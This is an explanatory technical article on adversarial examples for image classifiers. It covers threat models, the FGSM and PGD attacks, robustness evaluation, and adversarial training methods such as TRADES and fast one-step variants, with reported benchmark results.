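# Three families of defence against adversarial examples: adversarial training, perturbation removal and smoothness enforcement

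## Adversarial examples and the three places to defend against them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a trained model misclassifies it, while its true class stays the same. In a typical example, an attacker changes nearly every colour value in a photograph of a dog by an amount too small to notice, and the model outputs "cat" with high confidence. Random noise of the same size almost never has this effect, so the attacker has to compute the change, usually from the model itself or from a similar one.

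The problem matters most where someone gains from a model's errors, as with spam filters and malware scanners. Researchers have proposed many defences, most of which act in one of three places. Adversarial training changes the examples the model learns from. Perturbation removal cleans the input before the model receives it. Smoothness enforcement limits how fast the model's output can change as its input changes.

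### The 2013 findings

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, credit two groups with finding the weakness independently. The first, from computer security, was Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013). In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, they trained classifiers to separate malicious PDF files from harmless ones by counting keywords in each file's structure. Their attack followed the gradient of the classifier's score, which is the direction in which a small change to the input moves the score fastest. They allowed the attack only to add keywords, because deleting objects can corrupt a PDF. Five to ten additions were enough to get almost any malicious file past a linear support vector machine (a classifier that adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold). The attacker did not need the real model, because a substitute trained on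 100 files worked nearly as well.

The second group worked on deep networks for images and gave the phenomenon its name. For an image $x$ and a chosen wrong class $l$, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change $r$ that makes the classifier $f$ answer $l$:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+r)=l \ \text{ and } \ x+r\in[0,1]^m .$$

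The second condition keeps all $m$ pixel values within the legal range of 0 to 1. On handwritten digits, changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to a person, but the classifier was still 51% accurate. Depending on the pair of models, between 2% and 87% of the altered digits also fooled a network other than the one they were made for. This property, called transferability, makes it possible to attack unseen models.

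### Threat models and budgets

No classifier can withstand every change to its input, since a large enough change turns one object into another. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows and which changes are allowed. Biggio and colleagues also included the attacker's goal in the threat model. The goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack).

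On images, the allowed changes are nearly always those below a certain size. If $\delta$ is the change, the two common measures of its size are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2}.$$

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest size the threat model permits. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows every colour value to change at once by up to 8 of its 255 steps. An ℓ2 budget allows the attacker to change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly.

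A few budgets have become conventional. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for defended image classifiers, uses 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, it uses 4/255 in ℓ∞. These budgets are a proxy for whether the altered image looks the same to a person, and the proxy fails when the budget is large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than half its range can turn any image a uniform grey.

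The other half of the threat model is what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model, its weights and its defence, and can compute gradients through all of them. A black-box attacker lacks the weights. Some black-box attackers can send inputs to the model and observe its outputs, while others have to build adversarial examples on a substitute model and hope they transfer. *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) tested an intermediate case it called gray-box, in which the attacker has the classifier's weights but doesn't know about the defence in front of it.

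Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, argue that white-box attacks are unrealistic against most deployed systems, because companies guard their weights, and that transfer attacks are the real threat. That seems right as a description of practice, but researchers still test defences mainly in the white-box setting because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once someone discovers how it works. The demanding form of this test uses an adaptive attack, designed for the particular defence under study.

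### Why a small change can move the output a long way

The arithmetic is easiest to see in a linear classifier. Take a colour image of 32×32 pixels, which has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 input values between 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies each value by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and chooses class A if the score is positive and class B if it is negative:

$$s(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{3072}w_i x_i+b .$$

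Suppose each weight is either +0.02 or −0.02. A perturbation δ changes the score by $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 who wants to lower the score moves every value by the full 8/255, downwards where the weight is positive and upwards where it is negative. Each value then contributes only 0.02 × 8/255 ≈ 0.00063, but all the contributions have the same sign:

$$3072\times0.02\times\tfrac{8}{255}\approx1.93 .$$

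An image that began with a score of +1.5 ends at −0.43, and the answer flips from A to B.

Now let a coin toss decide the direction for each value, keeping the size at 8/255. Most of the contributions cancel. The expected change in the score is zero and its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{3072}\times0.02\times\tfrac{8}{255}\approx0.035 .$$

Random signs will not flip the same image, because the total would have to land more than forty standard deviations from its mean. The two perturbations are equally large by either norm, but the aligned one is $\sqrt{3072}\approx55$ times as effective as a typical random one.

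Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made this argument in general form in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. With $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, the aligned change moves the score by $\varepsilon mn$. This shift grows in proportion to $n$, while the ℓ∞ size of the change stays the same. Even a very simple model is therefore vulnerable when its inputs are high-dimensional, as images are.

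The choice of norm also matters. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the attacker's best change to the same classifier moves the score by 0.5 × 0.02 × √3072 ≈ 0.55, which would not change the predicted label. The 8/255 perturbation has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times that budget. Results at "8/255" and at "0.5" are therefore not directly comparable, and the 0.5 budget is easier to defend against.

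The linear account is less settled for deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that modern networks behave linearly enough for it to apply, because they are built largely from linear pieces, which are easy to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by tracing the linear regions crossed between an input and its adversarial version. The two lay in different regions, and the network was less linear in the attack direction than in random directions. The hypothesis is therefore not literally true, but its arithmetic still explains why many tiny coordinated changes can have more effect than much larger uncoordinated ones. The attack based on it also works well on non-linear networks.

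### FGSM and PGD

That attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It uses the model's loss $L(\theta,x,y)$, a number that is high when a model with weights θ gives a poor answer on an input $x$ of true class $y$. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

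For the linear classifier above, this reproduces the aligned perturbation exactly, and no ℓ∞ change of the same size does more damage. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model (logistic regression) to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. On a deep network, the gradient is accurate only near the starting point, so one long step can overshoot or go in the wrong direction.

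Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many short steps instead:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big).$$

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π brings the input back within the allowed budget. One run in the ℓ∞ case goes as follows.

1. Choose a random starting point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
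3. Move each value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Clip each value so that it lies within ε of the original and inside the legal pixel range, then go back to step 2.

For an ℓ2 budget, the step follows the gradient instead of its signs, and the projection shortens any change that exceeds the budget. An earlier attack, the basic iterative method, used the same loop. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) note that the version by Mądry and colleagues differs only in its random start, which significantly improved the attack.

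Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, but with very similar losses. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. The result is fairly strong evidence about the networks they examined, but it does not cover networks with uninformative gradients, which several later defences turned out to have.

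### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a stated attack within a stated budget, so it depends on which attack is used. Mądry and colleagues reported the following results for a single adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

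| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, made on an undefended copy and transferred | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps, made on a separately trained defended copy and transferred | 64.2% |
| FGSM, white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |

Every row uses the same network. An attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, so measured robust accuracy is an upper estimate, and a better attack can lower it.

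Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, aimed to make that estimate harder to inflate. They traced many failures of PGD to its fixed step size, which testers often choose badly, and to the usual loss, cross-entropy. When a model puts nearly all its probability on the right class, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying all the model's scores by a large constant has this effect without changing the model's answers, so the model seems more robust under PGD than it is.

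Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each new defence. The first is a version of PGD that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls. The second is the same algorithm with a different loss,

$$\frac{s_{\text{rival}}-s_{\text{true}}}{s_{\text{1st}}-s_{\text{3rd}}},$$

where $s_{\text{true}}$ is the score of the true class, $s_{\text{rival}}$ is the best score among the wrong classes, and $s_{\text{1st}}$ and $s_{\text{3rd}}$ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Rescaling the scores changes the top and the bottom of the fraction equally, so the trick with the large constant no longer works. In practice AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss and aims at nine wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, searches for the nearest point across the decision boundary. The last, Square Attack, uses no gradients at all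 and relies on up to 5,000 queries to the model. An input counts as robust only if it survives all four.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported for all but two models (all but one with a version that takes slightly more computation), and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. AutoAttack has been the standard test since, and RobustBench uses it to rank entries. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 entry at 8/255 has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy.

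Croce and Hein offered the set as a minimal test for new defences, and it should still be read that way. A fixed set cannot adapt to an unusual defence. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, calls the state of reliable evaluation "contested and evolving". An average can also hide a weak minority of inputs, which Jung and Szyller (2026) tried to measure in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*. They deliberately mislabelled 1% of the training images, chosen because they lay near a decision boundary. After adversarial training, a standard attack within 8/255 succeeded on 36.82% of ordinary images that the model had classified correctly. On mislabelled images where the model had learned the wrong label, a change within the same budget restored the original label 91.10% of the time. The comparison is somewhat lopsided, since the second attack pushes each image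 towards its true class, but it shows how uneven robustness can be within one model.

Certified accuracy, which does not depend on attacks, is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a guarantee that no change within the budget alters the answer. The guarantee is either certain or holds at a stated confidence, depending on the method. Certified accuracy can be too low, because a method may fail to prove robustness that is there, while accuracy measured under attack can be too high. The true figure for a given model and budget lies between the two. Brau and colleagues caution that a certificate for a single input establishes only that the answer is stable, and that a confidently wrong answer can also be stable.

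### Where a defence can act

The linear classifier can illustrate the three families. It is vulnerable because an attacker can move the score by 1.93, and many images have scores closer to zero than that.

Adversarial training acts on the training examples. An attack such as PGD perturbs them during training, and the model learns to give the right answer on the perturbed versions. Perturbation removal acts on the input, passing it through a separate function $g$ before it reaches the classifier $f$, so the system computes $f(g(x))$. If $g$ erases the pattern of small aligned changes, the score returns to roughly its value before the attack. When $g$ is a generative model that reconstructs the input, researchers call this purification.

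Smoothness enforcement acts on the function itself by limiting its Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of the change in the function's output to the change in its input. For the linear classifier, with input change measured in ℓ∞, this constant is the sum of the absolute weights, 3,072 × 0.02 = 61.44. Multiplying it by the budget of 8/255 gives 1.93 again, so any image whose score is further than 1.93 from zero is provably safe at this budget. The defender tries to keep the constant small while maintaining a large margin, which is the gap between the predicted class's score and the next highest score.

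Others divide the field differently. Guo and colleagues separated model-specific defences, which enforce properties such as invariance and smoothness through training, from model-agnostic ones, which try to remove perturbations from the input. Their first group includes both adversarial training and smoothness enforcement. This is defensible because both change the model, whereas a cleaning step can be placed in front of a classifier that somebody else trained. *Keep It Real* (2025) divides defences into adversarial training, purification and "architecture improvements".

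Wei, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Layer Strategic Ensemble Defense Against Adversarial Examples*, list gradient masking as a separate category, alongside adversarial training and input transformation. Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients no longer guide an attack, although adversarial examples still exist. It is better classified as a way defences fail, because it can arise in any of the three places. Kurakin and colleagues observed that many forms of adversarial training unintentionally cause it.

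Detectors, which reject suspicious inputs instead of classifying them correctly, fall outside the three families.

Defences also differ in the kind of evidence that supports them. Jung and Szyller separate empirical defences, which testers can assess only by attacking them, from certified defences, which come with a guarantee. Smoothness enforcement includes both kinds. A known limit on the Lipschitz constant gives a guarantee for particular inputs, while a penalty that only encourages smoothness during training does not.

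## How adversarial training works

Ordinary training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has changed each example in the most harmful way the budget allows:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, the outer minimum is the training, and 𝔼 is the average over examples. Mądry and colleagues put the problem in this form, which they trace to the statistician Abraham Wald's work on worst-case decisions. If the loss stayed small for every allowed change to an input, no allowed change could fool the model on that input. But finding the exact inner maximum for a deep network takes too much computation, so training uses an approximation, which doesn't guarantee this robustness.

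### One training step

The usual approximation is PGD. One update of the weights goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of training images with their labels, for example 128 of them.
2. Freeze the weights and run PGD on each image, starting from a random point within the budget.
3. Pass the altered images through the network and compute the average loss against the original labels.
4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, update the weights, and discard the altered images.

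The training procedure generates adversarial examples for the next batch by attacking the updated weights, so a defender can't prepare them in advance.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 and seven steps of 2/255 each, enough to cross most of the allowed range from any starting point. They ran PGD once per image in each update. Restarting it would have added little, since the same image gets a new random start each time it appears in training.

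### The exact solution for a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, the inner problem has an exact solution, which Goodfellow and colleagues derived for logistic regression. Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1. With two classes and a single score, the margin is $m=y(w\cdot x+b)$, which is negative when the answer is wrong. The logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. It rises as the margin falls, so the attacker wants the smallest possible margin. When $y$ is +1, the attacker moves every input value by ε against the sign of its weight, and when $y$ is −1, by ε in the direction of that sign. Either way the margin falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and the worst-case loss is

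$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L=\log\!\Big(1+e^{-(m-\varepsilon\|w\|_1)}\Big),\qquad \|w\|_1=\sum_i|w_i| .$$

In the 3,072-value classifier of the previous section, the attack lowers every margin by 1.93. An image with a margin of 1.5 has a loss of 0.20 before the attack and 0.93 after it. An image with a margin of 10 has a loss of only about 0.0003 after the attack.

Differentiating the worst-case loss gives the training step. With learning rate η and $m'=m-\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, the update is

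$$w\leftarrow w+\eta\,\frac{1}{1+e^{m'}}\big(yx-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)\big).$$

Ordinary training has only the $yx$ term (with $m$ in place of $m'$). The extra term pushes every weight towards zero, which lowers $\|w\|_1$ and so weakens the attack. The fraction in front shrinks as the margin grows, so images that are already safe hardly affect the weights.

That fading is the main difference from L1 weight decay, a standard technique that adds a multiple of $\|w\|_1$ to the loss. Weight decay penalizes large weights even when the images are already safely classified. It also overestimates what an attacker can do to a deep network, as Goodfellow and colleagues found on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. Adversarial training worked well there with ε = 0.25, but a weight-decay coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer was already too large, and the network got stuck at more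 than 5% error on the training set.

A linear model cannot be flat around each training point and still give different outputs at different points, so it can do little to resist adversarial examples except shrink its weights. A deep network with enough units can represent a function that has both properties. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this as a reason for optimism, but noted that ordinary training does not steer the network towards such a function.

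### Why the gradient at the worst case serves for the update

Step 4 above treats the altered images as fixed, although changing the weights would also change the best attack. In the linear case this makes no difference, because holding the worst-case input $x-\varepsilon y\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ constant and differentiating the ordinary loss there gives exactly the update above.

The general justification is Danskin's theorem, a result from 1967 about the gradient of a maximum. If a single perturbation δ* attains the inner maximum and the loss is smooth in the weights, then

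$$\nabla_\theta\max_{\delta}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta^*,y).$$

After a very small change in the weights, the attacker gains almost nothing by moving away from δ*, so the trainer needs only the direct effect of the weights on the loss. It can treat δ* as a constant instead of differentiating through the PGD steps that produced it.

Deep networks do not meet the theorem's conditions. Their usual building blocks have points where no gradient exists, though Mądry and colleagues expect training never to land exactly on one. More seriously, PGD finds a local maximum, which may not be the global one. Mądry and colleagues argue that a local maximum is still the true maximum over some smaller region, so the update lowers the loss at that adversarial example, though not necessarily the worst loss over the whole budget. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*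 (2023) gives an example in which a poor inner solution produces an update of zero, so training stops even though the worst-case loss could still fall.

Even when the attack finds a perturbation with the highest possible loss, a step against the gradient there can raise the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre et al., 2023) showed this with a counterexample, disproving Mądry and colleagues' corollary of the theorem, which stated that such a step lowers the worst-case loss. The failure can occur when perturbations tie for the highest loss. Suppose a model has two weights, and two perturbations of the same image tie. The gradient with respect to the weights is (1, 1) at the first perturbation and (−2, 1) at the second. If the attack finds only the first, training moves the weights by −η(1, 1). The loss at the first perturbation falls by 2η,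 but the loss at the second changes by −η(−2 + 1) = +η. The worst-case loss therefore rises, and a smaller learning rate would not prevent this. Lowering the second weight alone would have reduced both losses.

Exact ties may be rare, but near-ties probably are not, because when Mądry and colleagues ran PGD repeatedly, the runs ended at many distinct points with almost the same loss. The update uses only one of those points.

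Latorre et al. proposed a remedy that collects several adversarial examples per image and looks for a direction that lowers the loss on all of them. On CIFAR-10, this raised robustness faster early in training. But ordinary PGD training did better on networks with the most common components (ReLU units and batch normalisation), and Latorre et al. say current theory cannot explain why. The standard update is therefore justified mainly by experience. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) similarly says that the theorem does not strictly apply, but that the resulting networks are robust in practice, at least to the kind of perturbation used in training.

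### From one-step to multi-step training

Szegedy and colleagues had already trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial examples in 2013, but their attack was too slow for extensive experiments. FGSM, which needs a single gradient, made the idea practical. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the clean loss and the loss on FGSM examples:

$$\tfrac12 L(\theta,x,y)+\tfrac12 L\big(\theta,\;x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_xL(\theta,x,y)),\;y\big).$$

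On MNIST with ε = 0.25, adversarial training reduced the network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the trained network did misclassify an example, its average confidence was still 81.4%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, and those networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of FGSM examples. This fits the fact that random changes mostly cancel out while aligned changes add up, so random noise seldom produces a difficult training example.

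With adversarial training, the error rate on unaltered digits also fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, and to an average of 0.78% with a larger network. At this stage, the method looked like a way to improve ordinary accuracy that also brought some robustness.

These results were limited because the test used the same one-step attack as the training. Mądry and colleagues trained one network architecture on CIFAR-10 in three ways and tested each version with both attacks at 8/255.

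| Trained on | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained on FGSM examples was more accurate under FGSM than on unaltered images, and it had no robustness to PGD. Mądry and colleagues explain that one-step examples are so limited in variety that a network can learn to recognise them. When the perturbation budget is small, FGSM and PGD find similar examples and the problem largely disappears. Their own method dropped unaltered images from the loss and trained only on PGD examples. The resulting 45.8% accuracy under attack was a large advance in 2017, though they called it "still far from satisfactory".

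"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports that robust training needs a larger network than ordinary training, because the network has to separate whole regions around the training points instead of the points alone. Very small networks trained against PGD on MNIST predicted the same class for every image, although they could learn to classify the digits with ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, widening the layers tenfold raised clean accuracy under PGD training from 79.4% to 87.3%, but raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack only from 43.7% to 45.8%.

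The robust MNIST network was small enough to inspect. Its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, each of which only set pixels below a cutoff to zero. This erases small changes to dark pixels. When Mądry and colleagues built such features into networks by hand and trained them normally, PGD fooled the networks on every test image, so thresholding was evidently not enough without the rest of what the robust network had learned from adversarial training.

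### TRADES: separating accuracy from stability

Training only on altered images combines two demands, that the model be right and that its answer be stable. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) introduced a method called TRADES that separates them:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

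The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. In the second, $f$ gives the model's probabilities for the classes, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the attack moves those probabilities from their original values. The weight β sets how heavily the loss penalises this change. With β = 0, this is ordinary training. A larger β makes the model more stable but worsens its fit to the clean images.

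Suppose a model with two classes gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 after the attack. The clean loss is −log 0.9 ≈ 0.11, and the divergence between the two predictions is 0.9 log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23. With β = 1, the total loss is 0.33, and about two thirds of it comes from the divergence. With β = 6, the total is 1.46, and the clean loss makes up only about 7% of it.

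The second term does not use the true label. If the model misclassifies the clean image, the penalty still rewards the same wrong answer for every perturbation within the budget, and only the first term trains the model towards the correct one. The PGD attack now maximises the divergence. Because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at the clean image, PGD has to start from a slightly displaced point.

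*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) includes both methods in a comparison on CIFAR-10. With ResNet-18, a fairly small network, TRADES had lower clean accuracy than standard PGD training (79.62% against 82.00%) but higher accuracy under PGD (48.78% against 45.80%), which is the trade-off β is meant to control. With a larger network, WRN-50-2, TRADES had lower accuracy both on clean images (74.03% against 76.49%) and under PGD (44.38% against 46.54%). On CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, TRADES again had higher accuracy under PGD with ResNet-18 and lower with WRN-50-2. Separating the terms gives the trainer a useful control, but it does not reliably produce a better model.

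### Replacing the worst case with a probability

That work, from September 2026, is mainly about a larger change to the objective. Zhang and colleagues aim for probabilistic robustness, the probability that the model's answer stays correct when the perturbation is drawn at random from a distribution around the image (in their case a Gaussian, or bell curve). A model can score well on this measure even if a few adversarial examples remain nearby.

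They cannot maximise that probability directly, so they maximise a lower bound on it. They write the bound with a KL divergence between two distributions, but after terms cancel, the bound depends only on constants and the average loss over random perturbations, and it rises as that loss falls. This average replaces the maximum in the min-max objective.

Random perturbations seldom cause errors, so the method samples harder ones. It starts each perturbation as random noise and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the loss while keeping the image close to the original, adding fresh noise at every step. To correct for this bias towards hard cases, it weights each altered image in the batch in proportion to $e^{-cL}$, where $L$ is the image's loss and $c$ is a positive constant, so images with higher losses count less. Standard adversarial training weights all the altered images equally.

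In the practical version, the constant $c$ is very small. A larger value would exclude the hard images from training altogether. With the example value of 0.001, an altered image with a loss of 10 gets a weight only about 1% below that of an image with a loss of zero, so the algorithm is close to equally weighted training on sampled adversarial examples. Much of its difference from PGD training probably comes from the sampling. Removing the weights lowered probabilistic robustness from 67.12% to 63.98% in one of the four test settings, at the largest noise level. In the other three, the change ranged from a drop of 2.94 points to a gain of 0.05.

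The method makes more sense for inputs disturbed by random noise, such as sensor readings, than for inputs an attacker can manipulate, such as spam. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it reached 80.62% probabilistic robustness at the largest noise level, against 77.03% for PGD training, at nearly the same clean accuracy. Under a PGD attack, its accuracy was 32.53%, against 45.80% for PGD training. Zhang and colleagues describe this second difference as a "nominal decrease" that agrees with their theory. It does agree, but thirteen points is a lot to lose if there is a real attacker, who will look for the rare perturbations that the average discounts.

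### The cost of the inner loop

Each PGD step needs one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. With $k$ steps, each update takes $k+1$ forward and backward passes, compared with one in ordinary training. With seven steps, training therefore takes about eight times as much computation. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) puts the figure at about ten times.

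"Free" adversarial training, from 2019, reduces computation by updating the perturbation and the weights in the same backward pass. One backward pass can compute gradients for both the input and the weights, but PGD training discards the weight gradients during the attack. The free method uses both, and replays each batch several times so that the perturbation can grow stronger. If it replays every batch eight times and makes an eighth as many passes over the data, it needs about as much computation as ordinary training. However, each perturbation is computed for slightly outdated weights, and the network sees the same images several times in a row.

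The "fast" variants return to a single attack step, so each update takes two passes. Interest in one-step training revived in 2020, when Wong, Rice and Kolter added a random start (Mehouachi and Jabari, 2025, *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*). Their method, RS-FGSM, moves every input value by a random amount within the budget, then takes one full FGSM step and clips the result back into the budget. N-FGSM, from 2022, draws the noise from a wider range and omits the clipping.

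### Catastrophic overfitting

The 2020 work also identified the main danger of one-step training, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. A network may gain robustness for many epochs (passes through the training data) and then quickly lose nearly all of it. Accuracy under multi-step attacks falls towards zero, but clean accuracy stays high and accuracy under FGSM stays high or even rises, so a trainer who monitors only FGSM accuracy will not notice the failure. The FGSM-trained network in the 2017 table has the same symptoms, with 95.1% accuracy under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD.

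The collapse is a form of gradient masking. One-step training minimises the loss only at the single point to which the gradient leads. The network can achieve a low loss there by becoming robust throughout the budget, or by distorting its loss surface so that the gradient at the clean image leads to a harmless perturbation. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* argues for the random start on these grounds, because if every attack begins exactly at a training point, the network need only distort its gradients at those points.

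Mehouachi and Jabari offer a more specific account, based on how a gradient spreads over the input values. FGSM moves every value by the full budget, whether its gradient is large or nearly zero. They measure the spread with a participation ratio, $(\|g\|_1/\|g\|_2)^2$, which is roughly the number of input values that contribute substantially to the gradient $g$. When all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image have gradients of equal size, the ratio is 3,072 and the FGSM step points exactly along the gradient. When 30 values account for nearly all of the gradient in equal shares, the cosine of the angle between the step and the gradient is $\sqrt{30/3072}\approx0.1$, an angle of about 84 degrees. In their experiments, the ratio dropped sharply just as the collapse began.

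Their method, lp-FGSM, makes the step depend partly on the size of each gradient component:

$$\delta_i=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{q-1},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1 .$$

As $p$ goes to infinity, $q$ goes to 1, the exponent goes to 0 and the formula becomes FGSM. At $p=2$ the step is proportional to the gradient. At $p=8$, a component a thousandth the size of the largest moves about 37% as far. Low fixed values of $p$ prevented the collapse but produced weak defences, and high values eventually led to collapse, so the method chooses $p$ separately for each image and lowers it when the gradient is concentrated. This usually prevents the collapse, which is better evidence that concentration causes it than the drop in the ratio, since that could equally be a symptom. However, a lower $p$ also makes the training perturbations smaller, which could account for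 part of the effect.

Mehouachi and Jabari compared four one-step methods on CIFAR-10 with the same architecture, averaging over three training runs. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, with each network trained and tested at the same budget.

| ℓ∞ budget | FGSM | RS-FGSM | N-FGSM | lp-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 74.72% | 71.47% | 73.14% | 76.14% |
| 4/255 | 61.58% | 54.85% | 59.81% | 62.12% |
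| 8/255 | 0.00% | 35.77% | 41.65% | 42.43% |
| 12/255 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 30.17% | 32.13% |
| 16/255 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 22.50% | 25.89% |

Plain FGSM training is competitive at small budgets but gives no useful robustness from 8/255 upwards. Clean accuracy does not reveal this failure, since at 8/255 plain FGSM has the highest clean accuracy of the four methods, 84.89%. Adding a random start only moves the collapse to a larger budget. In separate tests with 50-step PGD, Mehouachi and Jabari report 0.00% accuracy for RS-FGSM at 8/255 as well, so the method seems to be close to its limit there. The same pattern appears on ImageNet, where FGSM training kept 25.86% accuracy under PGD at 4/255 but only 0.08% at 6/255. At 8/255, lp-FGSM leads N-FGSM by less than one percentage point, hardly more than the variation between runs.

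### Fast methods under one protocol

Results for fast methods are hard to compare across papers because the networks and training schedules differ. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented more than twenty methods and used each to train a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs without extra data. Some of their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 follow.

| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Training time |
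|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49% | 7,027 s |
| LIET (one step) | 80.68% | 49.99% | 2,605 s |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% | 1,941 s |
| Free | 75.20% | 44.34% | 1,979 s |
| PGD without weight averaging | 85.35% | 44.33% | 6,954 s |
| RS-FGSM | 77.66% | 43.09% | 1,902 s |
| FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28% | 1,996 s |

FGSM training scores 37.28% here instead of zero, probably because Pan and Yao saved the version of each network that did best against 10-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images. This let them pick a version from before a collapse. The earlier version keeps much of the robustness, but it lacks what the network would have learned in the remaining epochs.

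Pan and Yao conclude that good one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training with much less computation. Whether they surpass it depends on whether the PGD training uses weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the weights over the course of training. Averaging adds six points to PGD training, and according to the benchmark's protocol the fast methods used it too. LIET comes within half a point of PGD with averaging and takes 37% as long to train. Some other fast methods were erratic. ELLE, for example, averaged 32.46% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 25 points.

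Mehouachi and Jabari observe that the strongest one-step methods share two features. They start the attack from a point other than the clean image, and they penalise differences between the model's scores at the start and end of the attack step. The penalty resembles the second term of TRADES. GradAlign, another remedy, penalises differences between the gradients at neighbouring points, which makes it partly a smoothness method. It reached 47.99% but took 5,612 seconds, losing most of the time that one-step methods save over PGD.

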